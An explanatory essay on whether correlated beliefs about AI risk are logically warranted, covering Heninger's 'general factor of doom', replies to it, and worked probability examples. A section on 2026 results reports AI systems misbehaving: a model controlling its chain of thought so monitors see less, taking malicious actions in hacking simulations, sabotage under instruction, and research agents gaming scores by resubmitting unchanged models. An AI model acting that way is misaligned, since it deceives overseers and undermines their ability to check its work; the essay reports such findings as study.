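# Which correlations among AI risk beliefs are logically warranted

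## Which beliefs about AI risk go together, and why is that disputed?

Beliefs about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tend to be correlated. People who expect AI to match human professionals within a few years often also expect it to surpass them soon afterwards, think it will be hard to control, doubt that governments will cope, see a high chance of disaster, and want development paused. People who doubt one of these views often doubt the rest. Since at least 2022, people who work on the subject have argued over whether there are good reasons for these beliefs to go together or whether people answer each question from a general mood of alarm or calm.

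### The six beliefs

A person's timeline is the probability they assign to each possible date for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work. "Probably by 2030" is a short timeline. Much longer ones are common among the AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey set a demanding test for AGI, requiring a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50%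 by 2050, and 75% by 2065.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives earlier dates than the panel. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs this forecasting group, put his median for an "automated coder" at mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland put his at mid-2030. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. That is a lower bar than the panel's AGI, so the definitions explain part of the twenty-year gap. The dates also depend on assumptions about policy. The group's August revision, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made explicit that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

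Takeoff speed is the time AI needs to get from some stated level to a higher one. The AI Futures Project measures roughly from when AI writes all the code to when it outdoes the best experts at everything. A one-year gap would be a fast takeoff, and the project's model produces takeoffs that last anywhere from less than six months to more than five years. By November, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo was writing that the intelligence explosion (a runaway in which AI speeds up its own improvement) would come in 2027 "after all". That month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI progress at the developer Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from the models. OpenAI used a similar measure on itself and found only a small increase.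 Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, grants that some systems can already improve their own ability to make improvements, but denies that this demonstrates a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, and people disagree about how hard it is. Pessimists say nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI do what we want. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, holds a similar view. He told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that building superintelligence with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong". At the other end, Gyges's *Against Doom & Pause AI* treats AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way physics and biology are, perhaps more so.

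Beliefs about institutional competence concern whether governments and companies will act sensibly and in time. Pessimists expect Congress to still be holding hearings when disaster strikes. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, described a poll in which few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI. Forecasters are less pessimistic than that might suggest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A government that restricts a release could still be slow or clumsy about everything else.

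Many people call the probability of an AI catastrophe p(doom). A typical estimate, "one chance in ten that AI kills everyone", is incomplete because, as Harford (2026) argues in *The problem with P(doom)*, a usable forecast needs a defined event and a deadline. Published estimates differ on both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that its panel's experts gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2050, defined as AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about 50% and names no year. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and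 experts, in which three mathematics professors in Gothenburg gave the highest estimates, 60–80% for extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control before 2050.

The sixth belief is a preferred policy, such as "stop training larger models until we know how to control them." Gyges rejects the position that only a complete and prolonged ban is rational. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of the companies that build the most advanced models have asked for a slowdown, but President Trump resists even that for fear of losing ground to China. TVW quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the biggest danger is the capture and centralised control of AI. He is therefore wary of the remedies that alarmed people favour. He also thinks the danger of an AI takeover is overblown, so he fits the pattern in which people who see less risk also dislike the remedies.

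### Heninger's "general factor of doom"

The best-known complaint about this bundle of beliefs is Jeffrey Heninger's *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He wrote it after a survey of climate experts' views on geoengineering puzzled him. He guessed that people first settle how doomed a situation feels, and that this feeling then determines their answers to specific questions. He thought people should instead answer each question separately, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and only then work out a probability of doom.

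To make the guess testable for AI, he listed nine questions:

1. How long until someone develops AGI?
2. How hard a takeoff will follow?
3. How fragile are good values, so that a near miss is as bad as a wide one?
4. How hard is it to teach an AI a system of values?
5. How hard is it to make an AGI corrigible, that is, willing to let people correct it?
6. Will simple alignment failures come before catastrophic ones?
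7. How likely is extinction if nobody solves alignment?
8. How hard is it to design good governance for research that makes AI more capable?
9. How hard is it to put that governance in place and enforce it?

Three of these divide the question of how hard alignment is into parts that could easily have different answers, and two do the same for institutions. None is about what ought to be done, so his test doesn't cover the sixth belief, policy.

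Heninger expected some pairs of the nine answers to go together, and he expected people to disagree about which. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, seemed to him to believe that short timelines and fast takeoffs are anti-correlated. Someone else might sort the questions into "AGI is simple" and "aligning things is hard", and expect links within each group but not between them. A third person's answers on governance and on alignment would depend on whether they think people and AGIs are alike. Heninger concluded that, because such arguments support so many different patterns, correlation across all nine questions would be surprising and would suggest that a general factor of doom drives the answers.

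He compared the effect to the halo effect, where a single good or bad impression of a person or brand colours every other judgement of them, and to the fallacy of mood affiliation, where people respond to the mood around an argument instead of to the argument. But he noted that, unlike with these biases, people who hold the whole bundle have detailed arguments for it and describe plausible futures. It bothered him that so few futures got attention. In a footnote, he suggested picking "doomy" or "not doomy" at random for each of the nine questions, then trying to write a believable story that fits. If a good number of the 512 combinations yield decent stories, a community that discusses only the two extremes has narrowed its view too far.

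Heninger acknowledged that his essay offers little evidence. He had only a "vague impression" that people's answers correlate, and a quick look at survey data from machine-learning researchers showed no pattern. His argument also depends on the questions being mostly separate, which his critics denied.

### Kokotajlo's reply, and what he gave away

Kokotajlo replied in the comments on Heninger's essay that he agreed in spirit, but that timelines, takeoff speeds and probability of doom "really should be heavily correlated". He was surprised that people's views on them were not more closely correlated.

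Kokotajlo described two opposing effects that link timelines to takeoff speed. If takeoff is slow, middling AI speeds up research well before AGI, which brings AGI nearer, so slow takeoffs cause short timelines. But timelines and takeoff speed also both depend on how much training AGI requires. The more it requires, the later AGI arrives and the more gradual the climb to it. Kokotajlo thought this second effect was stronger, so that on balance short timelines and fast takeoffs go together, but he gave no numbers for either effect. He recalled Christiano agreeing in conversation that AGI by 2030 would probably mean a very fast takeoff. If he remembered correctly, the disagreement Heninger had pointed to is smaller than it looks. Kokotajlo thought it obvious that short timelines and fast takeoffs make catastrophe more likely, since an early or sudden arrival leaves the world less time to prepare,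 react and correct mistakes.

Richard Korzekwa then drew a line through the middle of the bundle. Suppose AGI is an "attractor state", something that current research will fall into by default and with little warning. That one view yields pessimism about timelines, takeoff, the difficulty of alignment, the consequences of failing at the first try, and coordination. It does not yield some other opinions that, in his experience, the same people hold:

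- that warning shots (limited AI incidents that alert people to a larger danger) will produce no useful change in behaviour at all;
- that someone is sure to pour resources into AGI, even against a serious effort to prevent it;
- that narrow AI, built for particular tasks, has no strategic importance;
- that the cost of computing power will keep falling on or near its trend.

The attractor view implies that coordination is hard because AGI will arrive suddenly, but it does not imply that the relevant people are incapable of coordinating however long they have. Korzekwa allowed that a broader view, on which AI, institutions and civilisations are all hard to align, might lead to some of the beliefs that do not follow from the attractor view, but he found the case for strong correlations "iffy".

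Kokotajlo basically agreed. He wrote that the four opinions should in theory be only mildly correlated with views on timelines and takeoff, and that someone should measure the correlation in practice to find out how much of a doom bias people have. This is a real but limited concession. He keeps the core of the bundle, the three beliefs he had defended, but gives up the claim that they explain the surrounding pessimism about how institutions and people behave.

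A commenter who writes as leogao defended correlation more generally. He said his answers to the nine questions fit together because they come from one underlying model, and that not every combination of answers is coherent. His answers were not uniformly pessimistic. He leaned towards short timelines, mostly assumed a fast takeoff and put the chance of extinction above 90% if alignment goes unsolved. However, he did not expect it to be hard to teach values to an AI, thought simple failures were already happening, and considered good governance relatively easy to design but hard to enforce. One person's answers prove little, but a single feeling would not produce this mix. People whose beliefs came from a mood could also say that their model implies them, so this defence works only if the person making it can explain how the model leads from one answer to the next.

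### Correlation across people, dependence within one person

Both sides use the word "correlated" in two senses. It can describe a pattern in a population, for example when people with short timelines also tend to have low opinions of government. It can also describe a relation between two propositions in one person's credences (their degrees of belief), where learning that the first is true would change how likely that person thinks the second is.

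Two beliefs can be correlated across a group without being connected in any member's reasoning, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose Ana gives 90% to AGI by 2035 and 90% to governments mishandling AI, but sees no connection between them, so news about one wouldn't change her view of the other. Ben gives 10% to each and also sees no connection. In a group made up of people like Ana and Ben, the two beliefs are perfectly correlated, though nobody thinks either bears on the other. Now suppose everyone gives 50% to AGI by 2035, with a 40% chance of catastrophe if it comes by then and 10% if it doesn't. Each person's overall chance of catastrophe is 25%, and would change to 40% or 10% on learning whether AGI comes by 2035. A survey would still find no correlation, because everyone gives the same answers.

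Heninger's proposed test measures beliefs across a population, but his diagnosis is about how individuals think. Kokotajlo argues in the opposite direction, from how the world works to what a survey should find. That inference is sound if people broadly agree on how the beliefs are linked and disagree about the inputs, such as how much training AGI needs. Otherwise, a correlation in the survey may have come from people's friends and what they read.

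Some survey data show how one person's beliefs about AI depend on each other. In the panel's risk survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. The median answer was 2% if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. An expert with these credences who went from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress should therefore raise the estimate from 2% to 10%, which is still far below Irving's 50%. Irving may well hold different conditional credences, and his estimate is for a narrower event, the death of everyone. Still, if most alarmed people shared the experts' view of how much speed matters, their disagreement with the experts could not be mainly about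 speed.

The dispute is about whether, for each pair of beliefs, the truth of one is a reason to raise or lower confidence in the other, and by how much. Kokotajlo and Christiano show that even the direction can be in doubt, and the difference between "heavily" and "mildly" in Kokotajlo's own comments is one of strength. Once we know the direction and rough strength of these links, we can work out how much clustering they would produce among people who reason well but disagree about the facts. Heninger's general factor, or some other explanation, is needed only for any clustering beyond that.

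## How strongly should one belief move another?

One belief can settle another, make no difference to it, or have any effect in between. A settles that B is true if A entails B, meaning that B is true in every case where A is true. "AGI arrives by 2035" entails "AGI arrives by 2045", so anyone who gives 60% to the earlier date must give at least 60% to the later one. The converse fails because AGI could arrive between 2035 and 2045. Few of the disputed pairs involve entailment. For example, it is logically possible for AGI to arrive next year and be docile, or to arrive in 2090 and kill everyone.

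A probabilistically supports B if B is more likely when A is true than when A is false. The strength of the support is the probability of B if A is true minus the probability of B if A is false. In the Forecasting Research Institute's median answers, catastrophe is about eight percentage points more likely under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. A negative difference means that A counts against B. For instance, learning of one cause of an event can make a rival cause less likely, an effect known as explaining away.

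If the difference is zero, A and B are independent, and learning whether A is true gives no reason to change one's mind about B, or vice versa. For example, whether the first AGI appears in an even-numbered year is presumably independent of whether alignment is hard.

### Compatible in every combination, yet correlated

People come in nearly every combination of height and weight, yet taller people tend to be heavier. Similarly, two claims can each be true or false in any combination, while the truth of one still makes the other more likely. People debating AI often overlook this when discussing the orthogonality thesis.

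Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. He drew intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at each point. A footnote limits the claim to logical possibility and notes that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. But the main text also refers to the "independence" of intelligence and goals, and *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper on the same thesis, similarly explains "orthogonal" as "varying independently of each other, to some extent".

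The orthogonality thesis gives no probabilities for the goals of the machines that people will actually build, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence is almost certain to be hostile. But a reader could easily take it to mean that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces what follows from that reading. If a machine's intelligence gives no information about its goals, and only a sliver of all possible goals is compatible with human survival, then a superintelligence is almost certain to be hostile. The post also reports a poll on what the thesis implies, in which 14 of 16 respondents chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship". In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The polls can't establish how common the misreading is, because the samples are tiny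 and some respondents may have taken "no relationship" to mean "no strict implication".

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The weak form is that for any workable goal, some possible agent has that goal. The strong form is that such an agent need be no more complicated than the goal requires. Both forms concern possible designs, and neither settles what researchers would want to build. Nearly all developers want an AI that is friendly to humans. If friendliness is about as easy to build as anything else, most advanced AIs will be friendly even though hostile ones are possible. If developers obtain intelligence by copying human brains, the copies may inherit human motives. Bostrom, however, thought that a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build than human-like values, which is a reason to expect such goals.

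The thesis therefore gives only modest support to the belief that alignment is hard. It removes one reason for optimism, the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be good. Someone who never held that idea should hardly change their view of how hard alignment is after accepting the thesis.

Heninger's exercise of writing a story for each of the 512 combinations of gloomy and cheerful answers has the same limitation. A believable story shows that the answers are compatible, but that combination could still be a hundred times less likely than another.

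### The conditional-difference test

The law of total probability splits a person's credence in B into the part that comes with A and the part that comes without it:

P(B) = P(B if A) × P(A) + P(B if not A) × (1 − P(A))

Write D for the conditional difference, P(B if A) − P(B if not A). Collecting the terms that contain P(A) gives:

P(B) = P(B if not A) + D × P(A)

Now take two people who agree on both conditional probabilities and disagree only about A. Subtracting one person's credence in B from the other's cancels the first term:

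gap in B = D × gap in A

Suppose two people think catastrophe has a 60% chance if AGI comes soon and a 50% chance if it comes late, but one gives 90% to "soon" and the other 10%. The first person's overall risk estimate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%, and the second's is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 50% = 51%. They disagree about timing by 80 points but about catastrophe by only eight, because timing changes the risk by only ten points and 0.8 × 10 = 8. Even if one were certain of "soon" and the other of "late", their estimates of catastrophe would differ by only ten points.

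This makes it possible to tell how much of a disagreement a link can explain. If the second person's conditionals were instead 15% for early AGI and 5% for late AGI, their overall risk estimate would fall to 6%. The two people would still agree that early arrival adds ten points, but their overall estimates would be 53 points apart. Timing would account for eight of those points, and the other 45 would come from their different views of how dangerous AGI is whenever it arrives. Arguing about dates would not reduce those 45 points.

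If one belief supports another, the second also supports the first, though not always as strongly. For the person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 51%, learning that AGI is coming soon raises it to 60%. Learning that a catastrophe is coming would raise the chance that AGI comes soon only from 10% to about 12%.

### What a correlation coefficient hides

Opinion surveys usually summarise a link with a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the answers follow a straight line, but not how steep the line is. If everyone shares the same two conditionals but people differ about A, the formula above puts everyone exactly on one line, so the correlation is perfect. This is true even if D is one percentage point, in which case moving from 10% to 90% on short timelines raises the risk of catastrophe by less than one point.

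In practice people also differ in their baseline, the probability they give to B if A is false. Suppose those baselines vary for reasons that have nothing to do with A, while D is the same for everyone. Then the covariance of the two credences is D times the variance of credence in A. Dividing by both standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread, gives the correlation that the link warrants:

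correlation = D × (spread in A ÷ spread in B)

When the spreads are equal, a conditional difference of 0.15 warrants a correlation of 0.15. A survey of 100 people would miss a correlation that weak about two times in three at the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the spreads differ, the same conditional difference warrants a different correlation, as the invented cases in this table show.

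| Conditional difference | Spread in credence in A | Spread in credence in B | Warranted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 30 points | 0.3 points (no variation in baselines) | 1.00 |
| 15 points | 30 points | 10 points | 0.45 |
| 15 points | 30 points | 30 points | 0.15 |
| 60 points | 30 points | 30 points | 0.60 |

The slope of the line is easier to interpret. If a survey records percentages, the average rise in B per point of A equals D in every row. Coarser questions can miss the link entirely, because the people at 59% and 51% would both tick "catastrophe is more likely than not".

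When the measured slope is steeper than the conditional difference, people who give more credence to A must also tend to have higher baselines. People with short timelines would then expect more danger than others even if they assumed AGI would come late. That may be reasonable, since one observation can be evidence about both beliefs, or it may come from mood or the influence of people around them. The test can detect the excess slope but not its source.

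### When the conditionals move

The test assumes that a person's conditional probabilities stay fixed while their credence in A changes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that when someone becomes certain of a proposition, the usual updating rule is right only if that proposition's relevance to every other proposition stays the same. His probability kinematics extends the rule to evidence that shifts a credence without making it certain, which is the normal case for AI forecasts. It recalculates P(B) from the new P(A) and the old conditional probabilities, and it needs the same constancy, known as rigidity.

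Evidence about AGI can easily break rigidity. Suppose the person at 51% sees a new system do months of research unaided, and raises "soon" from 10% to 90%. If they learn nothing about danger from how the system works, their risk should rise to 59%. But if the system also proves unusually easy to correct, they might lower their chance of catastrophe given early AGI from 60% to 45%. Their overall risk then falls from 51% to 45.5%. The evidence that leads someone to expect AGI soon can therefore affect their risk estimate as much as the shorter timeline does.

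People may also disagree about the conditionals from the start. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted disagreements about existential risk from AI by the type of premise at their root. Causal models made up 29% of all premises but about 40% of root disagreements, while factual premises made up 39% of all premises but 19% of root disagreements. A dispute over a causal model is close to a dispute over a conditional probability, because both concern what would follow from something. The counts don't show how many percentage points each kind of disagreement contributes, or therefore how often the simple version of the test fails. If people's conditional differences vary but are unrelated to their views on A or their baselines, the formula still works with the average difference. It fails if, say, people with short timelines are also the ones who think timing matters most.

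It helps when people publish their conditional probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a probability to each premise of an argument for catastrophe before 2070, conditional on the premises before it, partly so that readers who disagree can find where they disagree. It acknowledges that this procedure may introduce biases when an argument has many steps. It also treats the product of these probabilities as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false. The P(B if not A) term in the formula above accounts for that additional risk.

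### Logical, psychological and social constraint

Political scientists faced the same problem sixty years ago with opinions about taxes and welfare. Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used "constraint" for whatever binds a person's ideas together. Static constraint is how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. Dynamic constraint is the chance that a change in one opinion would force a change in another. These correspond roughly to correlation across people and dependence within one person.

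Converse divided the sources of constraint into logical, psychological and social, and thought the logical ones mattered least. Nobody can consistently want higher spending, lower revenue and a better budget balance, yet Americans who favoured more welfare services were also more insistent on cutting taxes. Logic constrains people's beliefs only when they consider the relevant ideas together. The psychologist William McGuire gave students a long questionnaire with the parts of a few syllogisms scattered through it. A week later their answers were more consistent, though nobody had pointed out how the parts were connected.

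Psychological constraint comes from arguments that feel compelling without being strictly logical, often because a broad view of people and society seems to tie many specific opinions together. The Shakers prized labour-saving inventions and built a prototype of the washing machine, but visitors who knew the Amish expected them to reject technology, because both were plain-living sects withdrawn from the world. Korzekwa's idea of AGI as an attractor state and Heninger's general sense of doom could both tie opinions together in this way, but only Korzekwa could explain which opinions followed from his idea and which did not.

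Social constraint has two forms. In one, people in the same social position share interests and information, so two of their opinions can go together because both depend on a third factor. In the other, a few people combine ideas into "packages" that spread to others, who see them as natural units. Converse distinguished knowing which ideas go together from knowing why. He expected most Americans to have picked up the idea that communists are atheists, but few to be able to explain the connection.

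Someone who learned about AI risk from one book or one circle of friends could likewise know that short timelines go with hard alignment without being able to give either conditional probability. Tight clustering of beliefs among specialists is therefore ambiguous. Specialists think about the questions more than others do, which should remove inconsistencies, but they are also the most exposed to these packages of views.

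### Does belonging to a cluster count against your beliefs?

Hrishikesh Joshi (2020) argued in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* that people's opinions on different political questions are often correlated. He used 406 online participants' answers to nine American political questions, on subjects such as abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. Opinions on the minimum wage and on the policing of African Americans correlated at 0.44, about as strongly as height and weight among male college students. One underlying factor explained 44% of the variation across all nine questions.

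Joshi's argument starts from a difficult physics quiz. Physicists' answers would cluster around the truth, while laypeople's would scatter. Two opposed clusters are harder to explain. If one party is reliably right about the questions that divide them, the other must be reliably wrong. Ignorance alone doesn't explain that, because people who guess on yes-or-no questions get about half of them right. A single mistake can make someone reliably wrong on connected questions. For example, an engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get every landing calculation wrong. But Joshi finds no plausible mechanism that would do this across unrelated questions. He concludes that committed partisans should moderate their views, and should do so more when the clusters are tighter and there are more unrelated questions. This problem doesn't arise for someone whose views all come from one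 principle.

Whether the argument applies to AI beliefs depends on what "unrelated" means. Joshi calls two issues orthogonal if a position on one doesn't commit you to a position on the other. Nearly every pair of AI beliefs would count as orthogonal, because hardly any entails another. Brian Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, objects that this sets too strict a standard for commitment. Views on public health care and public education are connected, though one can consistently favour the first and oppose the second. He suggests calling beliefs orthogonal if they are probabilistically independent given the evidence that bears directly on them, leaving aside evidence about who believes what. By that standard, timelines and takeoff speed may well be related, and a person who is wrong about how much training AGI needs could be wrong about both, like the engineer. Joshi's challenge is stronger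 against the surrounding opinions that Korzekwa found no reason to include, such as the certainty that warning shots will change nothing.

Hedden also denies that clustering is evidence of error. In his model, independent-minded people each have a better than even chance of being right on every question, and their errors are unrelated. The fully correct set of answers is therefore more common among them than any other set, so they cluster around the truth. Other people copy an opinion leader and form other clusters. Almost everyone who is right about everything therefore belongs to a cluster, so learning that you are in one should make you more confident that all your beliefs are true.

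The truth cluster in this model can be very small. If independent thinkers had a 60% chance of being right on each of Heninger's nine questions, treated as yes-or-no, about 1% of them would get all nine right, compared with 0.2% if they were tossing coins. A cluster that small could not account for a large bloc at either extreme. The model also assumes that people's errors are unrelated, which is doubtful for AI forecasters who read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, because a misleading result could push them all the same way.

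Hedden's conclusion supports partisans less than it first appears to. With two clusters and no other evidence, he holds that confidence should rise to nearly 100% on the questions where the clusters agree and fall to about 50% where they disagree. He and Joshi therefore both recommend less confidence on the disputed questions. Evidence about the questions themselves can restore that confidence, as can finding on reflection that you worked out your answers independently. In a two-cluster version of the model, someone who instead realises that they copied their answers should become nearly certain of the other side's, because the model guarantees that one of the clusters formed around the truth. Nobody has shown that this is true of the clusters of beliefs about AI.

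## Can one piece of evidence rightly move several beliefs at once?

A size-12 footprint in fresh mud suggests that a burglar is tall and that he came after the rain. It should raise a detective's confidence in both conclusions, even though the burglar's height is not evidence of when he came. In the same way, one piece of evidence can rightly raise confidence in two beliefs about AI, even if neither belief is a reason for the other.

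### One observation, two updates

In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio determines how far an observation should move a belief. The ratio is the probability of the observation if the belief is true, divided by its probability if the belief is false. Updating means converting the credence to odds, multiplying by the ratio, and converting the result back to a probability.

Suppose someone gives 30% to "AGI soon" and 40% to "alignment is hard", and treats the two as independent. Then an AI system does something that is three times as likely if AGI is soon as if it is late, and twice as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy.

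- AGI soon: 30:70 × 3 = 90:70, which is 56%.
- Alignment is hard: 40:60 × 2 = 80:60, which is 57%.

One piece of evidence can raise credence in two independent beliefs and leave them independent, provided its likelihood ratio for each belief is the same whether or not the other belief is true.

A survey would find a link anyway. If only half of a group has seen the observation, the half with 26 points more credence in early AGI also has 17 points more in hard alignment, a slope of about 0.65. The conditional difference predicts a slope of zero, but the excess here is not a sign of bias. The link is also fairly weak. If people's answers vary around these figures for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is only about 0.22. It would be about 0.49 if the better-informed half had seen two separate observations of this strength. Shared evidence can therefore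 produce tight clustering, but only if people differ over a lot of evidence and most of it points the same way on both questions.

### The second belief can move either way

The likelihood ratio for hard alignment could equally be one half. "AGI soon" would still rise to 56%, but "alignment is hard" would fall from 40% to 25%. Two results from 2026 show that evidence of AI progress can either raise or lower the probability that alignment is hard.

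OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and this is less reliable if the model can control what it writes there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that pairs exam questions with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Told to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a mug, then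 answered the question correctly.

How strongly this supports "alignment is hard" depends on the cause. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good results, and alongside its ability to solve problems without written reasoning. If this kind of control comes with capability, later models will be even harder to oversee, and the likelihood ratio is well above one. If it is a quirk of one training run that OpenAI can undo, the ratio is close to one. OpenAI is still investigating. Monitors can also use information beyond the chain of thought. When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly carry out sabotage, a monitor built for the test that could also see the model's actions caught nearly all of it.

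The claim that Astra is better aligned rests partly on a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, in which each model took over the last turn of an earlier session. An automated monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, and Sol 73 times. But the monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and Astra's chains tend to be shorter and to leave out more of the evidence a monitor needs. Astra may therefore have been flagged less partly because the monitor had less evidence to go on. In simulated hacking challenges run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

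The second result points the other way. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did alignment research on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, spend about 30 minutes training a small open model with it, and receive a score on three to five safety benchmarks. The score was the share of the gap between the starting model and a perfect result that the method closed. The evaluation disqualified any method that damaged the model's general abilities. The best method for each failure closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking (gaming a measure instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures,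 the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents never saw.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers covered, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

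AI that can do useful research is more likely if AGI is near. It also makes alignment work more likely to be finished in time, which is a reason to be less confident that alignment is hard in practice. The drop in confidence should probably be small, because all ten failures already had benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. People who think alignment is hard mostly worry about that kind of research, so they could have expected this success too. The agents also cheated on 39 of their 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model for another chance at a higher score.

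Suppose, for illustration, that the Astra result deserves likelihood ratios of 3 for "AGI soon" and 2 for "alignment is hard", and that the Anthropic result deserves 3 for "AGI soon" and 1/2 for "alignment is hard". Someone who starts at 30% on early AGI and 40% on hard alignment and updates on both results ends at 79% and 40%. Reading only about Astra would take them to 56% and 57%, and reading only the Anthropic paper would take them to 56% and 25%. A person who notices only the worrying results would therefore grow more pessimistic about both questions, even though each update would look reasonable. Someone who notices only the reassuring results can make the opposite mistake.

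### Beliefs that follow from a shared assumption

Several beliefs can also rest on one assumption about how the world works. Korzekwa's attractor view, that current research will by default fall into AGI with little warning, is a good example because each step from it is short:

- If current lines of research are enough, nobody has to wait for a breakthrough, so AGI comes sooner.
- If there is little warning, weaker systems do not show what is coming, and the climb from them to AGI is quick.
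- Alignment becomes harder because researchers have few nearly-AGI systems to practise on, and a failure at the first try is worse because nobody has had time to build defences.
- Coordination becomes harder because there is no obvious line at which to agree to stop, and people doing ordinary research could cross it by accident.

The surrounding opinions do not follow in this way. The view implies that there will be few warning shots, but not how people would react to one. If AGI is easy to fall into, nobody needs to pour resources into it against determined opposition, so the view gives no reason to expect that anyone will. It implies that narrow AI may have too little time to matter, but leaves open whether narrow AI could help people steer events if they had longer. Cheaper computing power would help to bring AGI sooner, but the view is about what research will run into and implies nothing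 about hardware prices.

A shared assumption can link beliefs much more strongly across a population than within any one person's beliefs. Suppose "AGI soon" has a 70% chance if the attractor view is true and 30% if it is false, "alignment is hard" has a 70% chance if the view is true and 40% if it is false, and the two are otherwise unrelated. Someone with 10% credence in the attractor view should then assign 34% to early AGI and 43% to hard alignment. Someone with 90% credence in it should assign 66% and 67%. Between these two people, credence in hard alignment rises by 0.75 percentage points for each percentage point increase in credence in early AGI.

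The link is much weaker within one person's credences. Learning that AGI was coming soon would slightly raise either of these people's confidence in the attractor view, and would leave their credence in hard alignment about five percentage points higher than learning that AGI was coming late. The difference is 12 points for someone evenly split on the attractor view, and zero for someone certain that it is true or certain that it is false.

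However, if the attractor view is the only reason for all these pessimistic beliefs, refuting it removes the support for all of them. Five conclusions drawn from one assumption are no better supported than the assumption, so anyone who offers them as five separate reasons for alarm is counting one reason five times. A sceptic who shows that AGI will give plenty of warning weakens all of them at once.

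### Trusting the same source on several questions

Most people rely on others for questions they have not examined themselves. If they trust the same forecaster or formal model on both timelines and alignment, their beliefs about the two will move together. This is reasonable when the source is competent on both questions, because finding that it is right about one is then evidence that it is right about the other.

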